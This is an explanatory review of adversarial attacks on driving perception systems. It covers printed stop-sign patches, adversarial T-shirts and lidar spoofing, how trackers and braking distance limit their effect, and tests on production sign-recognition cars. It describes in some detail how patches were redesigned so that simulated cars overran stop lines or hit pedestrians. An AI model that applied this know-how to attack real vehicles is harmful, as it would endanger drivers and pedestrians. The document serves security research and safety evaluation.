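# Adversarial examples in autonomous driving and aviation: which perturbations matter for safety

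## Perturbations, perception errors and hazards

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice back to 2004, when researchers got spam past e-mail filters by rewording it. The name came about ten years later, from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in which changes too slight for a person to notice made neural networks label images differently. Similar networks now detect pedestrians, signs and lane markings for cars and, in experimental systems, locate runways and taxiway centrelines for aircraft. Anyone who builds or approves such a vehicle has to know which altered inputs can cause a crash and which only lower a score on a test set.

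### What epsilon measures

To a network, an image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Call the image *x*, its correct label *y* and the network *f*. The usual definition asks for a change *d*, the perturbation, that meets two conditions at once:

$$f(x+d) \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|d\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The output must be wrong, and the size of the change must not exceed a limit, epsilon. In a targeted attack, the output must also be a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. *p* determines how to measure size. With *p* = 0, the size is the number of altered pixels. With *p* = 2, it is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which stays small when many pixels change a little. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value.

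Epsilon is therefore a quantity of pixels or grey levels. Researchers adopted it as a proxy for what a person would notice, but it is a poor one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but, for most images, is a large change in any of these norms. Where dark asphalt meets a white line, for example, the shift replaces a value near 0 with one near 255. A worse problem for vehicles is that neither condition refers to how far away the object is, how fast the vehicle is moving or how long the error lasts. Of two perturbations with the same epsilon, one might make the vehicle fail to detect a parked car on the far side of a junction, and the other a child in front of the bumper.

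### Kinds of perturbation and the access they need

The formula best fits a faint change to every pixel, which is about the hardest change to make on a real vehicle. The attacker has to alter the pixel values after they leave the camera and before they reach the network, which takes malware or some other way into the vehicle's computer. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inside attack. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), written from the perspective of the car-parts supplier Bosch, observes that it also scales poorly. An attacker who changes the surroundings instead can affect every vehicle that passes.

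A patch is a printed pattern that strongly changes a small region of the camera image. It appeals to attackers because they can put one in view with access only to the roadside, a sign or the back of a lorry. The printed pattern is fixed, but its image grows, tilts and changes brightness as the vehicle approaches, so designers optimise it over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. They usually also need the network's internal weights, which makes the attack white-box. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") that two-thirds of published attacks on driving software assumed white-box knowledge, 24.1% assumed partial knowledge, and only 9.3% used no knowledge of the vehicle's internals (black-box). An attacker without the weights can design the patch on a similar network and hope it also works on the target, but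 the results are usually weaker.

Light and radio signals can also cause errors. A projector can cast an image of a pedestrian onto the road. A spoofer can send false echoes to a lidar, the sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, and so add an object to its data or remove one. These attacks require equipment and good aim, but not necessarily any knowledge of the network. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar, assumes a roadside device that relies only on publicly available scan patterns, and cites earlier work in which such devices injected thousands of points per frame. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, however, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge that faking an object closer than 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars with robust detectors, and that narrow injection angles and newer hardware with randomised pulse timing limit the attack further.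 Forged satellite signals instead corrupt the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

Rain, glare, dirt and sensor noise perturb the input without an attacker. They are not optimised against the network, so a rainy frame will usually do less damage than an adversarial one with the same epsilon, but rain can affect a whole fleet at once. Gilmer and colleagues mention odder natural cases, such as stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs.

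### From the sensor to the road

A corrupted sensor reading must pass through several components before it can affect the wheels. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew this process as a graph, labelling each link with the conditions for an error to pass. Most of the conditions concern how precisely the attacker controls the error, how many consecutive frames it lasts and how close it is to the vehicle.

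Processing in a typical car starts with a detector, a network that takes each camera or lidar frame, perhaps 20 a second, and returns a list of labeled boxes. A modest change to the pixels can remove a whole box. Many vehicles then merge the results from different sensors. This sensor fusion can correct an error, since a car missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image, but it can also pass the error on if the corrupted sensor dominates the joint estimate. How often fusion corrects such errors is largely unknown. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 under fusion.

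The tracker then links boxes from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where each object will be in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new detection, so the tracker retains an object that goes undetected for one frame. A new object usually has to be detected several times before the tracker accepts it. In the simulations in *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for object detectors, a three-frame requirement filtered out momentary false detections. A hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack, which makes the system report an object that is not there, therefore both need a misperception pattern, a sequence of errors over successive frames.

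Filtering of this kind delays the response. One version of the *AdROD* defence reacts only after a tracked sign has been missing for several frames, and at high speed this delay uses up braking distance. A tracker can also make an error worse. If the detected position of a car drifts sideways over a few frames, the track may follow the drift, and the error then persists after those frames have passed.

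A perception error about a distant object can still affect how the vehicle drives, because the prediction stage extrapolates where each tracked object is heading. Zhang and colleagues consider a ghost car created with a lidar spoofer. To force hard braking directly, the ghost would have to appear right in front of the victim, where spoofing is difficult. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to sustain, and if its predicted path crosses the victim's lane, the planner may brake to avoid the predicted collision.

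The planner chooses a path and a speed. It can ignore an error that lies off the path, such as a phantom object in a lane the car will never enter, but it can also overreact. Researchers have made planners brake or detour by placing ordinary objects at chosen spots. The controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle's mass limits the effect of brief errors, so a steering command that is wrong for a twentieth of a second hardly shifts a car sideways. But the mass also sets a minimum stopping distance, and no later component can recover the distance lost to a late detection.

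In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input, whereas an open-loop test uses recorded frames. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on networks that drive from camera images, warns that errors can cascade in a closed loop, but they can also cancel out. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tests driving models that produce written reasoning along with a trajectory. In its closed-loop tests, corrupted text inputs led to new collisions and off-road driving for one model, but in some runs the deviation merely masked a failure that would have happened without the perturbation. The outcome varied with the model and the type of incident, so open-loop error alone was a poor predictor of it.

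The last safeguard against a perception error is the human driver, if there is one. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for. An attentive driver is good at catching errors caused by patches, since a stop sign with stickers on it still looks like a stop sign to a person, but a sudden swerve leaves little time to react. At Level 3, the driver may also get no warning, because the system requests a takeover only when it detects a problem, and a confident wrong detection doesn't trigger a request.

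### When a perception error becomes a hazard

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm in a given situation. The same perception error can therefore create a hazard in one situation but not in another.

In a hypothetical case, a detector loses a stationary van for half a second. If the car is in a car park, travelling at 10 km/h with the van 30 metres ahead, it rolls 1.4 metres during the gap and still has ample room to stop. On a country road, the van might be just past a bend and come into view at 65 metres, with the car travelling at 90 km/h. If the system takes half a second to react and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 57 metres to stop, which leaves it about 8 metres short of the van. The half-second detection gap adds 12.5 metres to that stopping distance, so the car hits the van at roughly 29 km/h.

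Testing the detector alone does not show whether a perception error leads to a hazard. A component-level test measures the output of one model, such as the share of frames in which it misses a sign. A system-level test measures the behaviour of the whole vehicle, real or simulated, with the rest of the software running in a closed loop. In a survey by Shen and colleagues, which mostly covers 2017 to 2021, only 25.4% of the works included any system-level test. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the figure was 7.4%. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues later searched the literature up to January 2024 and found only 21 papers that attacked a learned component and also reported a failure of the vehicle. An attack that usually fools the detector may still not affect the vehicle's behaviour. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang,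 Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports a stop-sign attack with a success rate of over 70% against the detector, but the simulated car still stopped every time.

### What the usual metrics leave out

Accuracy under attack is the standard measure of robustness. The tester perturbs each test image as harmfully as epsilon allows and counts how many the network still labels correctly. Nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so the tester approximates it with an attack algorithm, and a weak algorithm makes the network look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that closer testing showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. Even with a perfect attack, the measure would be an average over separate images that doesn't account for speed or distance.

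Attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the attacked model's output is wrong in the intended way. Its meaning depends on which frames are averaged. A rate of 70% could describe a sign that flickers in and out of detection all the way to the junction, or one that is missed at long range and then detected continuously over the last 20 metres, which is plenty of distance to stop at low speed.

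The common score for object detectors is average precision, which combines the share of real objects that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. It gives every object the same weight. Willers and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency brake in a car travelling at 30 km/h. If the detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away, the miss almost certainly has no consequences, since the car would need a minute to get there. Yet it counts the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues worry that this makes a network look less safe than it is. The score can also make a network look too safe, when hundreds of correct detections of distant people outweigh one missed pedestrian just ahead.

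Some newer metrics account for the driving situation. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines zones around the vehicle in which a collision is possible, and penalises failures to detect objects relevant to a collision. *EPSM* (2025) grades object detection errors by how critical they are and combines the result with a score for lane detection. Both scores measure only perception, so they cannot guarantee a safe vehicle, as both papers acknowledge.

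A certified radius differs from all of these in coming with a proof. One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out. The tester adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times over and records how often the network returns its most frequent label (probability *p*<sub>A</sub>) and the runner-up (*p*<sub>B</sub>). With high confidence, the most frequent label then stays the same under any perturbation whose Euclidean size is below

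$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Let black be 0 and white 1, and take σ = 0.25, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1. The radius comes to about 0.32. Spread evenly over a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that lets every value move by a fifth of one grey level out of 255. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that turns black into white has a size of about 87. The certificate is valid, and it has no bearing on the patch.

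### Safety and security

Serban and colleagues complain that the literature makes claims about both safety (unintended mishaps) and security (deliberate attacks) while measuring only robustness to small perturbations. The two need different reasoning. A safety argument depends on how often a perturbation occurs within the operational design domain and how much harm follows, so an input that never arises by chance hardly matters. In a security argument, the attacker picks the input, so its natural frequency is irrelevant. The argument depends instead on what resources and access the attack requires and whether something simpler would work as well.

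Simpler attacks than adversarial perturbations would often work. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either method requires no machine learning and works in any light and against every detector on the market. Designers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also go missing without an attack. This objection seems decisive against faint perturbations of road signs. It has less force against an attack that leaves the scene looking normal to other drivers because, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, a less conspicuous attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it.

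For safety purposes, an adversarial example mainly shows that a network is sensitive to some change. It does not show whether anything on the road will ever produce that change. Willers and colleagues describe this using two terms from a safety standard. A functional insufficiency is a limitation built into the system, and it stays latent until a triggering event, such as certain lighting, exposes it. Even then, the rest of the vehicle may keep the error from causing harm. Serban and colleagues, who insist that safety is a property of a system and never of an algorithm alone, give the example of a car that checks the signs it detects against a map.

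Hardening the network does not always help either, because it tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt the value of a stop-sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but does worse on unaltered signs. Cars encounter unaltered signs every day, and very few cars will ever encounter one altered by an attacker.

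## Stop signs with printed patches

A stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it is probably the best-known adversarial example in driving. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues presented it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a 2017 preprint that became a conference paper in 2018. They arranged the stickers to look like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore, and optimised them so that a network trained on 17 types of American road sign would classify the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. It did so in all 15 test photographs, taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away at various angles. They then fixed a phone to a car, filmed the approach from about 76 metres away at up to 20 mph, and ran the network on every tenth frame. It classified 84.8% of those frames as the speed limit sign.

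That network was a classifier, which labels an image that already consists mostly of one object. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a street scene. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the share of images that the network labeled as the speed limit fell to 70%, although it gave 90% of them some wrong label. The experiment did not involve a car that could brake in response.

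Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from an early version of this work. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the original attack had depended on the cropping. A tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the stickers didn't have to work despite them. A detector's boxes are less exact, and the pattern lands in a different part of the box from one frame to the next. The detector also receives more pixels of the sign and can use its surroundings. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

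The sticker team soon adapted its method to the YOLO object detector. In the video accompanying Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, YOLO misses the stop sign in almost every frame. This result did not establish whether a car would drive past the sign.

### A simulated car behind the detector

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023. They chose the most effective published attacks on four detectors: the detector version of the 2018 stickers, a 2019 patch and a 2022 patch. None of the earlier teams could supply source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks and printed the third from sign images that its designers shared. Their version of the 2018 stickers hid the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, compared with about 63.5% in the original work, so the copy seems faithful. Their project page lists their own code as "coming soon".

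Wang and colleagues printed each sign at full size, stood it at the roadside and filmed it with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, where the stop line drops out of the camera's view. Earlier studies had filmed while heading straight at the sign, which cars don't do. They divided the approach into nine bands, eight of them 5 metres deep and the nearest 1 metre, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, basing every detection rate on at least 400 frames.

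The researchers tested a simulated car on a map of San Francisco, on a sunny day at noon. In each frame, they took the sign's position from the simulator and either passed it to the car as a detection or deleted it at random, at the rate they had measured for that distance. If a patch hid the sign in 60% of the filmed frames between 15 and 20 metres, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections in that range. The rest of the driving system consisted of a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo (the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu) and standard speed and steering controllers. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each setting from random starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car went over the stop line.

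None of the attacks caused a violation. Ten runs is a small sample, since a true violation rate of 26% would still produce ten clean runs about one time in twenty. But every pairing of attack and detector had zero violations, which is unlikely to be luck.

The highest attack success rate, 71%, belongs to the 2018 stickers against YOLO v2, and it is less impressive than it looks. It is an average over the nine bands, and it counts every frame in which the detector missed the altered sign, including frames in which it would have missed an ordinary sign too. YOLO v2 never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaging the measured rates for unaltered signs in the same way shows how little the patches added:

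| Detector | Attack | Misses, unaltered sign | Misses, altered sign | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 2018 stickers | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | 2019 patch | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | 2022 patch | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 2022 patch | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2019 patch | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had avoided blaming stickers for errors the network would make anyway by counting an image only if the network labelled it correctly without them.

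### The system-critical range

An error about a stop sign can change the outcome only at certain distances, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range. The near end is the braking distance, because a car any closer will overrun the stop line no matter what the detector reports. The far end is the greatest distance at which the detector sometimes finds the unaltered sign, because a patch can't hide a sign that the detector would have missed anyway.

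A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* stops within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph.

The 2019 patch had a 53% success rate against YOLO v3 at 30 mph, mostly from frames taken more than 20 metres from the sign. The detector found the sign in 38% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, and in 90% between 15 and 20 metres. By the 15-metre mark, where the car had to brake, the system was tracking the sign, and the car stopped.

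The original measurement of the 2018 stickers falls even further short of this standard because it only covered distances up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car at 25 mph that hasn't started braking by that distance cannot stop at the line, so at that speed the whole measurement lies outside the system-critical range.

The rates for YOLO v5, the newest of the four detectors, show where the 2022 patch worked. The last column is for a version that Wang and colleagues redesigned for the whole car.

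| Distance | Misses, unaltered sign | Misses, 2022 patch | Misses, redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car must detect the sign at least 20 metres before the line to stop in time. With the 2022 patch, the detector still found the sign in 88% of frames between 25 and 20 metres. The patch had most of its effect farther away, where the car could miss the sign and still have time to detect it.

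### How a tracker keeps or loses a sign

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe how a tracker creates a track for an object after *H* consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it after *R* consecutive frames without one. They cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

Suppose that a patch hides the sign in a share *p* of frames, and that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more or less likely. The chance that the detector misses the sign in *R* given frames in a row is then

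$$P(\text{track lost}) = p^R.$$

With *p* = 0.9, the chance of *R* misses in a row is 53% for *R* = 6, the setting Wang and colleagues take from Apollo, but only 1.5% for *R* = 40, a setting from research on tracking. For *R* = 60, the chance is only 30% even with *p* = 0.98. Jia and colleagues concluded that no published attack was reliable enough to erase an object from such a tracker. A longer approach gives the attacker more chances at an unbroken run of misses, but not many more, because at 35 mph and 20 frames a second the car covers 31 metres in 40 frames.

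Preventing a track from forming is much easier than deleting one. With *p* = 0.9 and *H* = 4, the chance that an object is detected in four given consecutive frames is 1 in 10,000. A stop sign starts out too far away to detect, so a patch that already works when the sign comes into range only has to prevent a track from forming. The calculation with *R* therefore overstates how much the tracker protects against patches on stop signs. It applies to objects that the car is already tracking, such as the vehicle ahead.

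Jia and colleagues exploited the tracker's tendency to follow a drifting box. In 20 clips of recorded driving, they made the detector replace a vehicle's box with one shifted slightly to the side, so that the existing track moved away and the tracker needed *H* frames to start a new one for the vehicle. Attacking three consecutive frames almost always worked, whereas attacks that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time. At the recommended settings, the tracker loses the real vehicle for 0.2 seconds, which rarely matters on its own. But the stray track can last for 2 seconds and may trigger emergency braking if it drifts into the self-driving car's lane.

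### Patches designed for the whole car

After the null result, Wang and colleagues redesigned the patches. A sign's image grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly at the end, so the camera sees a small sign for most of the approach. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. Earlier designers had weighted all sizes equally and chosen the range more or less arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by how often a moving car encounters them and concentrated on those within the system-critical range.

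They compared old and new patches only at speeds where the car always stopped for the unaltered sign, which left six combinations of detector and speed. (The rule evidently excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. This is hard to square with their first experiment, which lists no violations for unaltered signs at any of the three speeds.) The old patches caused no violations in any of the six. The new ones did in all of them:

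| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | not compared | not compared |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | not compared |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rises by about 70 percentage points on average. Reweighting the sizes raised it by only 20 points on its own, and restricting the range raised it by 28. The null result was therefore due more to how people had been designing patches than to a limit on what a patch can do to a car.

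The redesigned patch had a lower overall attack success rate against YOLO v5 (62%) than the old stickers had against YOLO v2 (71%). Within the system-critical range, however, the redesigned patch had the higher rate, 57% compared with 33%. It also made the car overrun the line in every run at 35 mph, which the old stickers never did.

Low speed gave the car some protection. At 25 mph the car can stop in 10 metres, so the patch has to keep the sign hidden until the car is that close, when the sign is large and sharp in the image. The redesigned patch hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and at first it caused no violations at 25 mph. After a further adjustment, the violation rate rose to the 10% shown in the table.

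A violation in these results can mean that the car drove straight through the junction or that it stopped a little late. Late stops may well be common, since several of the patches lose most of their effect at close range. If a car at 35 mph first tracks the sign at 15 metres and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it crosses the line at about 18 mph and stops about 5 metres past it. That does no harm at an empty crossroads, but it could put the car in the path of a vehicle coming from the side.

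### Gentler braking

The old patches' failure to cause violations also depended on hard braking. Wang and colleagues tried the 2022 patch against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. They took 6 metres per second squared as a car's maximum deceleration and 3.4 as a safe one. With maximum braking, the patch still caused no violations. With the gentler rate, it caused them in 20%, 50% or 40% of runs, depending on the tracker setting, so the average over all six combinations was 18%. The redesigned patch averaged 98%. It worked in every run even with *R* = 40, which suggests that it kept the tracker from ever creating a track.

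The experiment didn't measure how often the car overran the line with an unaltered sign, so the 18% has no baseline. Braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. Between 35 and 40 metres, YOLO v5 detected the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames, so some of these violations might have happened without a patch. The braking formula also doesn't fully explain the results. The old patch hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres, so by the formula the car should have overrun the line almost every time. In some runs, the simulated car presumably braked harder than the nominal rate or approached more slowly.

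The formula also leaves out reaction time. A half-second delay at 35 mph adds 8 metres to the stopping distance, which moves the near end of the critical range from 20 to 28 metres. The old patch hid the sign in about half of all frames at 28 metres, compared with 12% at 20 metres. A car with slower software or gentler braking might therefore have failed against patches that the simulated car withstood.

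### The adversarial T-shirt

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the representative earlier attacks had any system-level effect. Their own test on pedestrians contradicts this if one reads it as a claim about patches in general. For that test, they took a T-shirt pattern that one of them, Kaidi Xu, had published with others in 2020 to hide its wearer from detectors. They counted how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian, again in ten runs per setting:

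| Speed | YOLO v2, old / new pattern | YOLO v3, old / new pattern | YOLO v5, old / new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The old pattern led to collisions in seven of the nine settings and in 47% of runs overall, compared with 82% for a version redesigned in the same way as the stop signs. The old pattern hid people at closer range than the old patches hid signs. Between 15 and 20 metres, for example, YOLO v5 missed 37% of pedestrians in the old shirt but almost none of the signs with the 2022 patch.

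Wang and colleagues do not give a collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, so we can't tell how many of the collisions the old shirt caused. The 100% rates for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph are especially doubtful because, at those speeds, the same detector apparently failed to stop the car for a plain stop sign. A person is larger than a sign and may be easier to detect from afar, but that is a guess, which runs with ordinary clothes could have settled. The results at 25 mph are sounder. With YOLO v3 and YOLO v5, the car never hit a pedestrian in the old shirt, so it would be very unlikely to hit one in a plain shirt, and the 50% and 70% collision rates for the new pattern must be almost entirely due to the pattern.

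The shirt was also tested under easier conditions than the signs. Wang and colleagues added the pattern digitally to recorded video, so it didn't have to work after printing or on the folds of a real shirt.

### What the simulation leaves out

The most questionable simplification is the random deletion of detections. On a real road, misses tend to come in runs, because the causes of a miss, such as the angle, the light or the pattern itself, barely change in a twentieth of a second. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 60% of frames within a certain band. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the sign in all of six given consecutive frames only 5% of the time. If instead the patch hides the sign throughout the band on 60% of approaches and never on the others, the average is the same, but the tracker loses the sign on 60% of approaches.

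Correlation can also help the car. In the same example, four detections in a row have a probability of 3% under independence, but they occur on 40% of approaches if hits and misses come in blocks, so a tracker that needs four detections would find the sign much more often. Random deletion may therefore have made the old patches look too weak at erasing tracks and the new ones too strong at preventing them. Replaying the filmed sequences of hits and misses frame by frame would have avoided this problem.

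Every detection that the simulator kept was correct. It always put the sign in the right place and never turned it into a speed limit sign, the error that Eykholt and colleagues had set out to cause. The car used only its camera and drove in sunshine. Wang and colleagues suggest checking pedestrian detections against lidar, which would make such attacks harder, though they don't regard it as a fundamental defence. Lidar helps less with a stop sign, because the sign's meaning is in its colour and lettering.

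The detectors were also stock models, and a better one might change the result. Faster R-CNN found the unaltered sign in every frame out to 45 metres. The 2019 patch hid the sign in 47% of frames in the farthest distance band and in none of the others. Wang and colleagues caution that their copy of the network probably differed from the one the patch was designed to attack. If so, the difference in weights may explain why the patch failed. The redesigned patches are all white-box attacks, and Wang and colleagues did not test the new design on Faster R-CNN.

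Wang, Luo and colleagues had planned to go beyond simulation. Their early summary of the project, *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2022), announced tests on a vehicle-sized research chassis. Their 2023 paper reports no such tests, and they write in it that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear. For a conference demonstration the following year, *Demo* (2024), they again combined printed signs and real video with a simulated car. They name testing production cars as an important next step. That adds a difficulty, because outsiders don't know the detector's weights or the tracker's settings and can observe only what the car displays or does.

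## Traffic sign recognition in cars on sale

Many new cars have traffic sign recognition. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a neural network that detects signs, and the dashboard shows the driver the current speed limit or an approaching stop sign. Car makers don't publish these networks, so an attacker has to design a patch using another network, called a surrogate model.

Ningfei Wang, first author of the 2023 simulation of stop-sign patches, later tested printed signs on real cars with Xie and other colleagues. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in early 2025, reports the results for four production models from leading brands. The researchers estimate that these models represent at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To protect the makers, they listed five models without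 revealing which four they had tested.

### Thirty combinations of patch, car and sign

The tests on cars covered only hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues found three published hiding attacks that had already worked on a printed sign against a network other than the surrogate: the detector version of the 2018 stickers; SIB, from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*; and FTE, from the 2022 paper *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. The researchers generated each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made six designs for each sign. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. With four cars, there were five pairs of car and sign to test, giving 30 combinations with the six designs.

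For each combination, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They worked on sunny days between 1 and 4 pm and used a light meter to keep conditions constant. They counted an attack as failed if the car displayed the sign correctly.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which the study calls C2. No patch hid a speed limit sign. The FTE paper had reported success against a commercial system, but that result did not generalise to the range of cars in the new test.

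Three runs are very few for any one combination. A patch that hid the sign on 60% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about one time in sixteen. But no combination gave a mix of successes and failures. A patch that works half the time would give a mixed result in three out of four sets of three runs, so mixed results should have been common if many patches had been moderately effective. The outcome seems to depend almost entirely on the patch, the car and the sign, at least at one speed and in one kind of light. More runs would probably have changed little, but testing more cars would have been more informative, because the 30 combinations include only five pairs of car and sign.

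Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than research models. This is true of the two patches that worked on C2, but the other four designs failed against the same sign. The average success rate for that sign was therefore 33%, lower than the original papers reported.

The figures of 6.67% and 51.6% also measure different things. Attack success rates usually count frames, but the dashboard test counts each approach to the sign as one trial. A patch that hides the sign for most of an approach therefore still fails if the sign then appears on the display.

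### A memory for signs

Three of the four cars kept a sign on the display after one brief detection. The researchers showed the car a stop sign for one second and then hid it. The car was still displaying the sign 60 seconds later. They ruled out map data as the source. The car had stored the sign's type and location and kept them until it no longer needed to react to the sign, for example after driving past it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

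Remembering a detected sign is sensible in ordinary driving, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the camera's view of it. This memory lasts far longer than that of the trackers in the stop-sign simulations, so a patch can succeed only by preventing the car from detecting the sign in the first place.

Memory has the opposite effect on an appearing attack. If the car once mistakes a poster for a stop sign, it may keep the false sign in memory even when the detector gets every later frame right.

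Suppose a patch never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. The usual attack success rate is 50%, whether the patch is meant to hide a sign or to make one appear. But a hiding attack fails every time, because the car memorizes the real sign in the far half. If the patch is meant to make a sign appear, the car memorizes the phantom in the near half and the attack always succeeds.

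### Scoring the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics. Let *t* be the shortest time in which a car can memorize a sign it detects. At speed *v*, the car covers a distance *vt* in that time, so an approach of length *d* contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, each of which gives the car one opportunity to memorize the sign. Let *f*<sub>j</sub> be the attack success rate in segment *j*. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, the probability of that is the product of the rates:

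$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j .$$

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails if it fails in every segment, which has a probability equal to the product of the failure rates, so

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

With a success rate of 50% in each of five segments, hiding succeeds with probability 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. Appearing succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%. Other rates give similarly large differences:

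| Success rate in each of five segments | Hiding, whole approach | Appearing, whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

The researchers then re-scored published attacks. Three white-box hiding results fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. Each new rate is roughly the original raised to a power between four and six, as if the attack had to succeed in four to six equally difficult segments of each approach. The rate for hiding attacks transferred to other research models fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

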